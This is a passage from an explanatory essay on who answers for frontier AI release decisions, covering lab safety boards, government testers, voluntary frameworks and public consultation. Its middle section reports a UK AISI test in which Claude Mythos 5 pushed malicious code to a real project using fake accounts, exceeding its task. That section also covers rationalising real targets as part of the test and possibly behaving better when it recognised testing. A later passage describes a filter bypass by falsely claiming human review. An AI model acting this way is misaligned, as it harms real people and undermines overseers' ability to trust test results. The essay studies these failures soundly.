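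This is approval in the sense used here, and two state officials have an interest in whether it works. But at the time of the restructuring, Kolter's three colleagues on the committee also sat on the company's board, so most of the committee helped run the company whose releases it could stop. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or delayed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has blocked any releases or approved them all. Press accounts of the erotic-chat decision mention objections from advisers, staff and investors, but no ruling by this committee.

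A board's power to stop releases is also useless if someone can release a model without asking the board. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest corporate partner, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft (2023) said in a response to the British government that models above certain capability thresholds would go to this board before their first release, and that the two companies had used this process for GPT-4.

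However, Microsoft had already quietly tested GPT-4 on the public in India through its Bing search engine in 2022, without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". In June 2024 a spokesman first denied to the New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, then acknowledged that a small one had included results from an early version. He said the board hadn't reviewed that test beforehand but approved it later.

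Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the test in court in 2026, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Musk accuses Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. Campbell thought the model itself posed no major risk but wanted safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably", according to CryptoRank.

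Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, made a more serious accusation about a different release. According to AI Directory, she said in a sworn deposition that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. If she is right, one executive's claim about the board's rules could be enough to keep a model from going before it.

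Microsoft's test in India was recognisable as a breach, rather than an ordinary search engine trial, because GPT-4 was supposed to go to the safety board first. But Microsoft, which ran the test, shared the board with OpenAI, which supplied the model, so each could blame the other. Altman suffered the clearest personal consequence, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. CryptoRank lists the test among the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to dismiss him briefly in November 2023. The directors' main complaint was that he hadn't been open with them.

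Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly chooses directors, though it occasionally has a veto over a Risk Report. Anthropic designed it in 2023 so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would eventually elect a majority of the board, which can replace the chief executive. This is a slow way to deal with a bad release, because new directors can't withdraw a model that people have already misused. Still, of these bodies, the trust has the most direct way to hold the person who made a bad decision accountable. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trustees might hesitate to provoke investors.

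### The three tests

The table applies the three tests to each body as outsiders can observe it.

| Body | Is the decision-maker named? | Must that person answer the advice with reasons? | Do consequences reach that person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | Partly; Altman announced the plan, but "we" decide | No | Not through the council |
| Google's 2019 council | No | No; it never gave any advice | No |
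| Axon's ethics board | In practice, the chief executive | Not before he acted; the resignations drew a public response | Bad publicity |
| FDA advisory committees | Yes, the officials who sign the decision | Largely; the agency publishes its reviews | Investigations, but rarely personal penalties |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Its members are known, but not who decided what | Only in private, if at all | State officials can act against the company |
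| Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | No; two companies shared it | Not publicly | Only indirectly |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes, the two officers who sign off | The trust receives their decision and the internal criticism | Yes, through the directors it elects |

The FDA's advisory committees have less power than OpenAI's safety committee, yet they do better on the first two tests because they vote in public and the agency publishes its reasons. A secret veto may prevent more harm than public advice because it can stop a release. But if the release goes ahead and causes harm, the chief executive can say the committee allowed it, and the committee can decline to discuss what it knew.

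OpenAI has a reasonable argument for confidentiality, because a public debate about a model's cyber capabilities could help attackers, and directors may speak more frankly in private. That argument is much weaker for the well-being council, whose members were concerned about lonely users and inaccurate age checks. OpenAI could have published those concerns in January, along with its reasons for going ahead, without helping criminals.

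## Who is responsible once a government has tested the model?

UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, are the two government bodies that regularly test frontier models. Neither can stop a company from releasing one. They test models with the companies' consent, and the companies may ignore what they find. A warning from either body therefore has no more legal force than one from a private tester, though the public may take it more seriously. A company that lists a government test in its system card can seem to have official permission for the release, and if the release goes badly, people will ask why the government didn't object.

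### What do the government testers receive?

The American centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, said in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the agreements provide for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. MeriTalk reported that the centre also planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. But the agreements aren't legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). A company could ignore the feedback or stop providing models without breaking a contract.

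The centre signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the developers may hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need such versions because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it for someone who gets around the safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the Commerce Department had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI plan.

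UK AISI gets much the same access. It can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, and it studies how models behave when they have an opportunity to misbehave. It tested a snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in this way before release, so, as with Apollo's early test of Claude Opus 4, the findings may not apply to the released version.

### An order, and a framework nobody can read

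Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI oversight on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The narrower order he signed on June 2 requires no licence, permit or clearance before release.

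Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The law firm DWT (2026) explains that they also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for its developer to give the government early access for up to 30 days. Newsday (2026) describes this as vetting for national security risks before public release.

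Thirty days would be a clear improvement on the week that METR had with an early version of GPT-4.5, but it is only a maximum. The classified measure also makes it harder to hold companies accountable, because outsiders can't tell whether a particular model crossed the threshold, and so whether the review applied to a model that skipped it. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them.

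The agencies finished the framework on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it covers cybersecurity tests of models before their release and that talks on the next steps had begun. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't seen the details before a White House briefing on August 4, people familiar with the plans told Semafor.

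The framework was still secret when CBS News (2026) reported on it on September 10, a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Astra is presumably the kind of model the framework is meant for, since it has a Critical rating for cybersecurity, but nobody outside the government and the companies it had briefed could check what the framework would have required of OpenAI.

Twenty-eight organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump on September 9 to publish the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that the government might need to withhold some portions, but asks to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. It also warns that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller labs and help the large ones capture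 their regulator.

The signatories wrote that early government access carries "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public." The framework is voluntary, so it gives the government no formal power to do this, but the signatories may be right in practice. A frontier lab may want government contracts and friendly legislation, so a private request from an official, with no signed order, could be enough to delay a release or limit it to a few customers. If the delay turned out to be a mistake, the lab could blame the government, and the government could reply that the lab had been free to refuse.

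The arguments for secrecy also don't apply to most of what the coalition asked for. An attacker would gain little from knowing which official receives the test results or whether a company has to reply to a warning.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't said how it will monitor whether they keep their promises, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

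The first deadlines came later, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Microsoft, which agreed in May to let the American centre test its models, isn't among the six. The minimum standards that auditors should check the companies' internal controls against aren't due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

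An auditor could still be useful after testers have examined the model, because an auditor can examine the company. The auditor can find out facts that outsiders usually lack: who signed off on a release, which warnings that person had read, and whether the company followed its own safety framework.

Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances, so the fact that labs hire the Accord's auditors is not enough reason to dismiss them. But financial auditors follow accounting rules that companies don't write, publish a signed opinion and may have to pay investors if they are careless. If a lab can pick a lenient auditor and keep the report to itself, the Accord's auditors will be more like the credit rating agencies before 2008.

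### How independent is the American centre?

The Commerce Department pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days as director of the government's testing centre. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of its parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

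The centre has also stopped publishing its research, including reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre had earlier published an evaluation of AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it evidently could make such results public. Without its reports, anyone who wants to know what it found in an American model depends on what the developer chooses to include in the system card.

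White House officials have recently asked the centre to report to them informally, two former government officials told the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. Critics fear the administration could politicize the centre's findings or tone them down to please the industry. Others think closer ties to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money.

Reporting to the White House need not weaken accountability. Voters can hold a president responsible more easily than an obscure division of the Commerce Department, and a president who formally took charge of the tests would have to defend them. The problem is that the reporting is informal, so if a finding changes after a telephone call, there may be no record of who asked for the change, and the centre's name will still be on the result. The anonymous account doesn't establish that this has happened, but the staff have no permanent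 director to refuse such a request on their behalf and no published reports that would reveal it.

### The test that reached real people

UK AISI publishes more about its work, including its worst mistake. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

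In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

The behaviour began on July 25, and nobody at the institute noticed until July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. The institute published its account a week later, which is fast for a government body reporting an embarrassing incident of its own.

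The institute blamed its own set-up for part of what happened. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it hadn't reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't built live monitoring for the test. The agents had no specific instruction to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a mistake in the task made it look impossible to solve by permitted means. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so the mistake can't fully explain its behavior.

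Anthropic's first response was more guarded. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. By the end of the month it was more critical of itself. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed the British incident together with three others, in which its models had broken into real systems during tests run by a private evaluator. The company attributed them to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

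Anthropic suspected that its training methods had contributed. A model that can earn rewards by cheating during training may learn to do harmful things to complete a task. Anthropic's reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms. The company also admitted that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, in its big security effort that spring.

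Both organisations published further investigations on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and noted that UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access but no longer did so by default. UK AISI accepted in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

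Its researchers also repeated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, although Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case.

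The two accounts agree on most of the facts. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on why newer models behaved better in these simulations, which could be because of better training or because the models recognised that they were in a test. If the training worked, Anthropic has fixed something, but if the models just recognise tests more often, a clean result from a government tester is weaker evidence about future releases than it used to be.

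### Who answers for harm during a test?

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged users' computers. The institute could have said that it never told the agent to deceive anyone, and Anthropic that the model was running on someone else's machines with its safeguards off. Both could have blamed the model for pursuing its goal too persistently, an excuse Nissenbaum called "blaming the computer".

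Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly helps here. Somebody at the institute decided to leave the internet connection open, and somebody decided that the run didn't need live monitoring. Somebody at Anthropic dismissed warnings about flawed training exercises, though nobody has shown that they caused this behaviour. These are separate decisions, and each organisation can answer for its own. The published accounts largely identify the decisions but attribute them to "we".

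It isn't clear which British minister should answer. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported that the Cabinet Office now oversees the institute. In October the institute's website still placed it within the science department, though the website may be out of date. The Cabinet Office didn't immediately reply when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police about possible breaches of the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking, or whether the people affected were considering legal action.

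The institute said it would ask METR for an independent review, and Anthropic also planned to work with METR on one. METR is an experienced critic of labs, but it depends on Anthropic for access. A parliamentary committee would know less about AI agents, but it could require officials to explain themselves in public.

A clear agreement before the test would have prevented some of the confusion. A source told Axios that, in a separate incident with OpenAI's models at a private testing company, the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. Anthropic now asks that, by default, every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards block internet access, verify the block before every evaluation, state what the model may and may not do, and monitor the run so that someone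 can end it.

These demands are sensible, but Anthropic made them of the people who test its models. It had also paused all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, and it decided when they could resume. Anthropic had a good reason for the pause, but it could presumably impose one without a good reason, and a government institute that relies on voluntary access would have no legal way to object.

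### What happened when Boeing did the government's checking?

Under American law, Boeing couldn't deliver its 737 MAX to airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, which it did in 2017. The AI testers lack this power to block a release. But the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, it relied on the judgement of people Boeing paid.

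The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at lower speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change. A false reading from a single sensor triggered it on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

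*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, found that years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the plane's software activated wrongly in a simulator. The official assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. The test pilot called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the agency.

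Boeing could partly blame the FAA for certifying the aircraft, and the FAA could partly blame Boeing, saying the company had misled it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million. Prosecutors charged one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

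UK AISI and the American centre avoid Boeing's conflict of interest because their own staff test the models. Unlike the FAA, which didn't know enough about Boeing's software, they may learn a great deal about a model, but they lack the FAA's power to refuse permission. Like the FAA, they still depend on the company to tell them what it changed after their review.

The 737 MAX is also a warning to people who want to turn government testing into approval. If Congress gave CAISI a veto over releases but left its budget at $10 million, the centre would soon have to rely on the labs' employees, or on auditors the labs had hired, for most of the checking. Its certificate would put the government's name on work the government hadn't done. Flying did become extremely safe while the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, which is a fair argument for delegation, but aviation had detailed standards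 and decades of accident investigations to learn from, and frontier AI has little of either.

### What governments are good at

Governments have some advantages that private evaluators lack. They know things about weapons and hostile states that they can't share with private testers, so they may recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to others. They don't depend on fees from labs. Someone in government should also ultimately have to answer to an elected legislature, though it may take time to establish who.

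Their tests have also led to fixes. In *Strengthening our safeguards through our collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said both institutes had attacked several versions of the filters that protect its models against misuse, including some before deployment. Testers found, for example, that falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the filter. Anthropic patched that weakness, and it redesigned part of its safeguards after another attack proved too general for a patch.

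OpenAI gave a similar account in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). UK AISI began probing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent's release, and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. US CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who also tricked the AI agent could have used them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. US CAISI had early access to the product but found these flaws in the released version, which is also a reason to keep testing after launch.

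The companies wrote these descriptions themselves and wanted the partnership to look good, but the flaws were specific and somebody evidently fixed them. Even the July incident can count in favour of government testing. Mythos 5 behaved badly in front of testers, who told the public within a week, whereas a company with a model to sell would have been under more pressure to keep quiet.

### Does a government test let the lab off?

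As long as government testing remains voluntary and advisory, the same person at the lab decides on a release and has the same responsibility for it as before. The two institutes made much the same point in the disclaimer about their o1 results. But a government test doesn't help outsiders find out who makes the decision at the lab. It also adds a second set of people whom outsiders can't identify, especially in the United States, where three agencies designed the framework, another division does much of the testing, and a White House office reportedly gets informal reports.

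The British institute does better on the test about reasons. It published what Mythos 5 had done, and Anthropic then explained in public why its model had behaved that way and what it would change. Anthropic was not obliged to reply, but silence would have looked terrible. A company that gets a private warning from the American centre faces no such pressure, because the centre no longer publishes its findings and the company's agreement to be tested isn't binding.

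Neither institute can punish an executive who ignores its advice, but governments as a whole have much more power. A chief executive who released a model against a written government warning would face very hard questioning before a congressional committee. Labs therefore have a strong reason to take such warnings seriously, provided that officials put them in writing and someone can find them later.

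The government is more likely to say nothing than to send a written warning, and its silence is harder to interpret. A lab might give the government its model for 30 days, hear no objection and release it on day 31. The officials may have found nothing, run out of time or decided that objecting wasn't their job. If the model then helps a criminal attack a hospital, the chief executive can truthfully say that the government had a month to object, though a court might not accept that defence, and the officials can say, also truthfully, that nobody asked for their permission. The framework could settle the matter by stating whether silence means consent, but the White House hasn't made it public.

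## What does asking the public for comment oblige a lab to do?

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires US federal agencies to ask for public comment before issuing a regulation and to answer the serious objections. In this process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule with an explanation, anyone may comment, and the agency then keeps, changes or withdraws the proposal. If the agency ignores a problem that commenters raised, a court may find the final rule unlawful, as Nossaman's *Supreme Court Clarifies Requirement for Agencies to Respond to Public Comments* (2024) explains. The Act doesn't cover private companies, so an AI lab that asks for comments owes the public little beyond what it has promised.

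An agency must consult the public but doesn't need its approval, so it may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose. It still has to reply to significant comments. Courts long treated a missing reply as a sign that the rule itself was unreasonable. According to Levin in the Yale Law Journal's online Forum, the Supreme Court went further about a decade ago in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association and called replying a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act.

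### Why can't an agency find its reasons later?

In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but it withdrew the requirement in 1981. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers were now planning automatic belts for about 99%, mostly of a kind that owners could easily detach for good. Insurers challenged the withdrawal in court.

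In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have required airbags, an obvious alternative it didn't discuss at all in its statement. The carmakers' lawyers suggested reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but White refused to consider them because they weren't the agency's own. The Court also wouldn't think of better reasons itself, since explaining the decision was "the agency's responsibility, not this Court's". NHTSA could still drop the requirement again if it could justify doing so.

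Public comments mattered more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts out of 23 states. It chose the most cost-effective controls assuming all 23 would take part. Commenters warned that if some states dropped out, EPA would have to redo its analysis. EPA responded by adding a clause that kept the plan in force for whichever states remained. Lower courts then blocked steps the plan depended on, and 12 states dropped out. Those states had accounted for over 70% of the emissions EPA meant to address.

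The Supreme Court voted five to four to pause the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, because they would probably win their case. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the clause showed EPA knew about the objection, but that "awareness is not itself an explanation". EPA published a fuller explanation after the Court had heard the case, but the Court didn't consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to what the agency had on record when it issued the rule.

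Under these rulings, the agency must give its own reasons when it issues the rule, because its lawyers can't supply them afterwards, the judges won't, and the commenters only gave advice. Officials also know from the start that they will have to justify the rule, which is one of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that people think more carefully. A lab that wrote in a system card that it had "considered feedback from experts" would fail the test in the Ohio case, whereas Anthropic's published reply to Apollo about Claude Opus 4 would at least give a judge something to examine.

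The duty to respond to comments has drawbacks. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a commentary on the case, Fortin objects that the Court faulted EPA for its reply to a single oblique reference in one comment, and that judges are substituting their own views on technical questions. The four dissenters thought EPA's method probably didn't depend on how many states took part. If a court can throw out a rule over one remark, the agency has a reason to answer every comment at great length, and readers may then struggle to find the answers that matter.

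Public consultation can also be slow. The government formally proposed its crash-protection requirement in 1969, and by 1983 it had issued about 60 notices without settling it. Much of the delay came from new transport secretaries reversing their predecessors, but a lab that releases several models a year couldn't work at anything like this pace.

### Who comments, and whose comments count?

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study of who influences federal rules, examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules issued between 1994 and 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

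Companies may have sent more useful comments, since they know what a rule will cost them and can pay specialists to explain it. Even so, a duty to answer significant comments most benefits people who can afford to write them. The comments quoted in the Ohio ruling came from bodies such as the Portland Cement Association and state environmental departments. A comment period on a frontier model would probably attract rival labs, large customers and well-funded campaign groups, but relatively few of the patients whose hospital might suffer an attack.

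### What have labs asked the public?

Labs have mostly avoided this bias by recruiting the participants themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They wanted a group that roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and location. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anthropic turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

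Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the public's model showed less social bias and was as good at language and mathematics. This was an experiment, and Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution for its products. But the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, mentions one new principle drawn from public input, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic reported that this reduced stereotyping. It didn't go through the public's other principles and explain why it had left them out.

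OpenAI began by paying other people to design the consultation. In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), its non-profit offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. OpenAI wrote that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. Each winning team recruited its own participants and asked its own questions, so there is no overall participant count or single result.

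Several teams found problems that any lab would face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), people's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and some teams found that participants recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Still, all the guidelines that one team produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. OpenAI reported no change to its rules as a result of the programme, so it had no rejected proposals to explain. It set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for using public input.

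That team's main consultation concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

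OpenAI had a researcher and, separately, an AI model propose changes to the Spec that would reduce the remaining disagreement. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording of one adopted change, which made clear that the chatbot may write political material for a broad audience regardless of the topic or politician. This change clarified an existing rule more than it set a new policy.

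OpenAI explained why it did not adopt some of the public's requests. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same reason and adds that OpenAI postponed another popular request, erotica for consenting adults, until it had done more research and product work. These are real answers, but a government agency would also have to say which evidence it relied on and defend that in court.

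In January 2026 OpenAI released the participants' reasons in a reusable form. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned them into about 15,000 criteria for good and bad responses to 986 requests. When 982 people, most of them from the original study, ranked new responses, they preferred the one that scored higher a little over 60% of the time. The criteria represent the participants' views and don't commit OpenAI to anything, but outsiders can now measure for themselves how far a model departs from what these people wanted.

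### Has a lab held a comment period on a release?

No frontier lab appears ever to have asked for public comment on whether to release a particular model. The exercises described above were all about how models should behave in general, and none of the participants could object to a launch. OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 study that it was less likely to adopt proposed changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. Its rules against helping with catastrophic harm are near the top, so public input has the least effect on the rules most relevant to a release decision.

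Labs have some good reasons not to hold a public comment period. Members of the public can't test a model they don't have, and a lab that described the model's weaknesses in enough detail for a useful discussion might help attackers. It would also reveal its plans to competitors. Someone who has never heard of a type of cyberattack may have little to say about whether the safeguards against it are adequate.

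Agencies have similar problems with urgent or sensitive rules, and the law lets them skip advance comment when they have good cause to find that it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The agency must state that finding, and courts can check it. Agencies that use the exception often invite comments after publication and later issue a revised rule. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that agencies asked for comments on 99% of the rules it reviewed that took effect in this way.

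A lab could do something similar by publishing its reasons for a release, taking comments after the launch and answering them before the next model. Sometimes it could also ask for comments before the launch. In the weeks between disclosing GPT-6 Astra's possible cyber risks and releasing the model, OpenAI could have asked the public who should get access first, a question people could answer without seeing secret test results.

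### Is public input just for show?

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) popularised the term "participation-washing" for consultation that mainly benefits the company doing it. They warn that a company can point to people's involvement as evidence that its system is fair or democratic, even though those people had little power over it. They also argue that much participation is work, often without pay or credit, because people's answers improve the product.

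OpenAI's 80% figure is open to this charge. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that participants "largely agree with the Spec", but they hadn't read the Spec. They had agreed with an AI model's reading of it, on examples that OpenAI chose. If OpenAI compared the responses two at a time, as its remarks on "pairwise preferences" suggest, random choices would have produced about 50% agreement. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant. It disclosed most of these limits and admitted that such an automated process might not offer enough legitimacy, which a company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to do.

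The charge is too strong if it means that public input changes nothing. Anthropic added a principle to a model it sold, and OpenAI rewrote part of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also attributes many later changes to public feedback. But the best-documented changes are small, and the labs chose which ones to make. Yackee and Yackee could compare comments with final rules because agencies publish both, but outsiders mostly have to accept a lab's own account of why it changed something.

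Participation-washing would be more serious if a lab cited one of these exercises to defend a release. No lab appears to have done so. A survey about a chatbot's manners, however large, would not justify releasing a model that went on to help someone attack a hospital.

### Who has to answer the public?

A federal rule carries the name of the official who signed it, but OpenAI's Model Spec has no such signature. OpenAI writes that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates, and that dozens of people have contributed text. It argues that many contributors make the document better because nobody can keep all of a model's behaviour and its effects in mind. That may well be true, but it also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. OpenAI could keep all the contributors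 and still name one person who approves the result.

OpenAI did better than Anthropic on the test about reasons in these exercises, because it explained why it had rejected two popular proposals. The way a lab asks affects how much it has to explain. If a commenter argues that EPA's analysis will fail if states drop out, EPA must answer the argument. If a participant ranks four chatbot responses, the ranking is counted in a percentage, which a lab can report without answering anyone. Recruiting a balanced group gives ordinary people more of a voice than they usually have in rulemaking, but each participant has a weaker claim to a reply than a commenter has.

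A company can sue if the EPA ignores its comments, and a court may strike down the rule, though the official who signed it rarely faces personal consequences. If OpenAI ignores someone's comments, that person can complain or stop using ChatGPT. Courts might hold a lab to a specific public promise about how it will treat comments, but labs have promised very little.

Consulting several groups can make it easier for a lab to avoid answering them. A large share of OpenAI's survey participants supported erotica for adults, which its well-being council later opposed. OpenAI acknowledged that the participants had judged the examples without considering children's safety or emotional dependence, which were the council's main concerns. OpenAI could therefore cite advice for either decision, and it had no duty to explain why it had followed one group over the other.

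## Who answered when a release was cancelled or went wrong?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after hurried safety tests, withdrew an update to it in April 2025 because it flattered people, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 before the public could use it. In all three cases the most important advice came from OpenAI's own staff, who, much like outside advisers, could warn the people in charge but couldn't make the decision.

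### GPT-4o: a launch party before the tests

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) reported in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a date set by the company's leaders. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper anonymously. A member of the team responsible for the tests said a week had been enough to finish them, but that the company was rethinking how it ran them.

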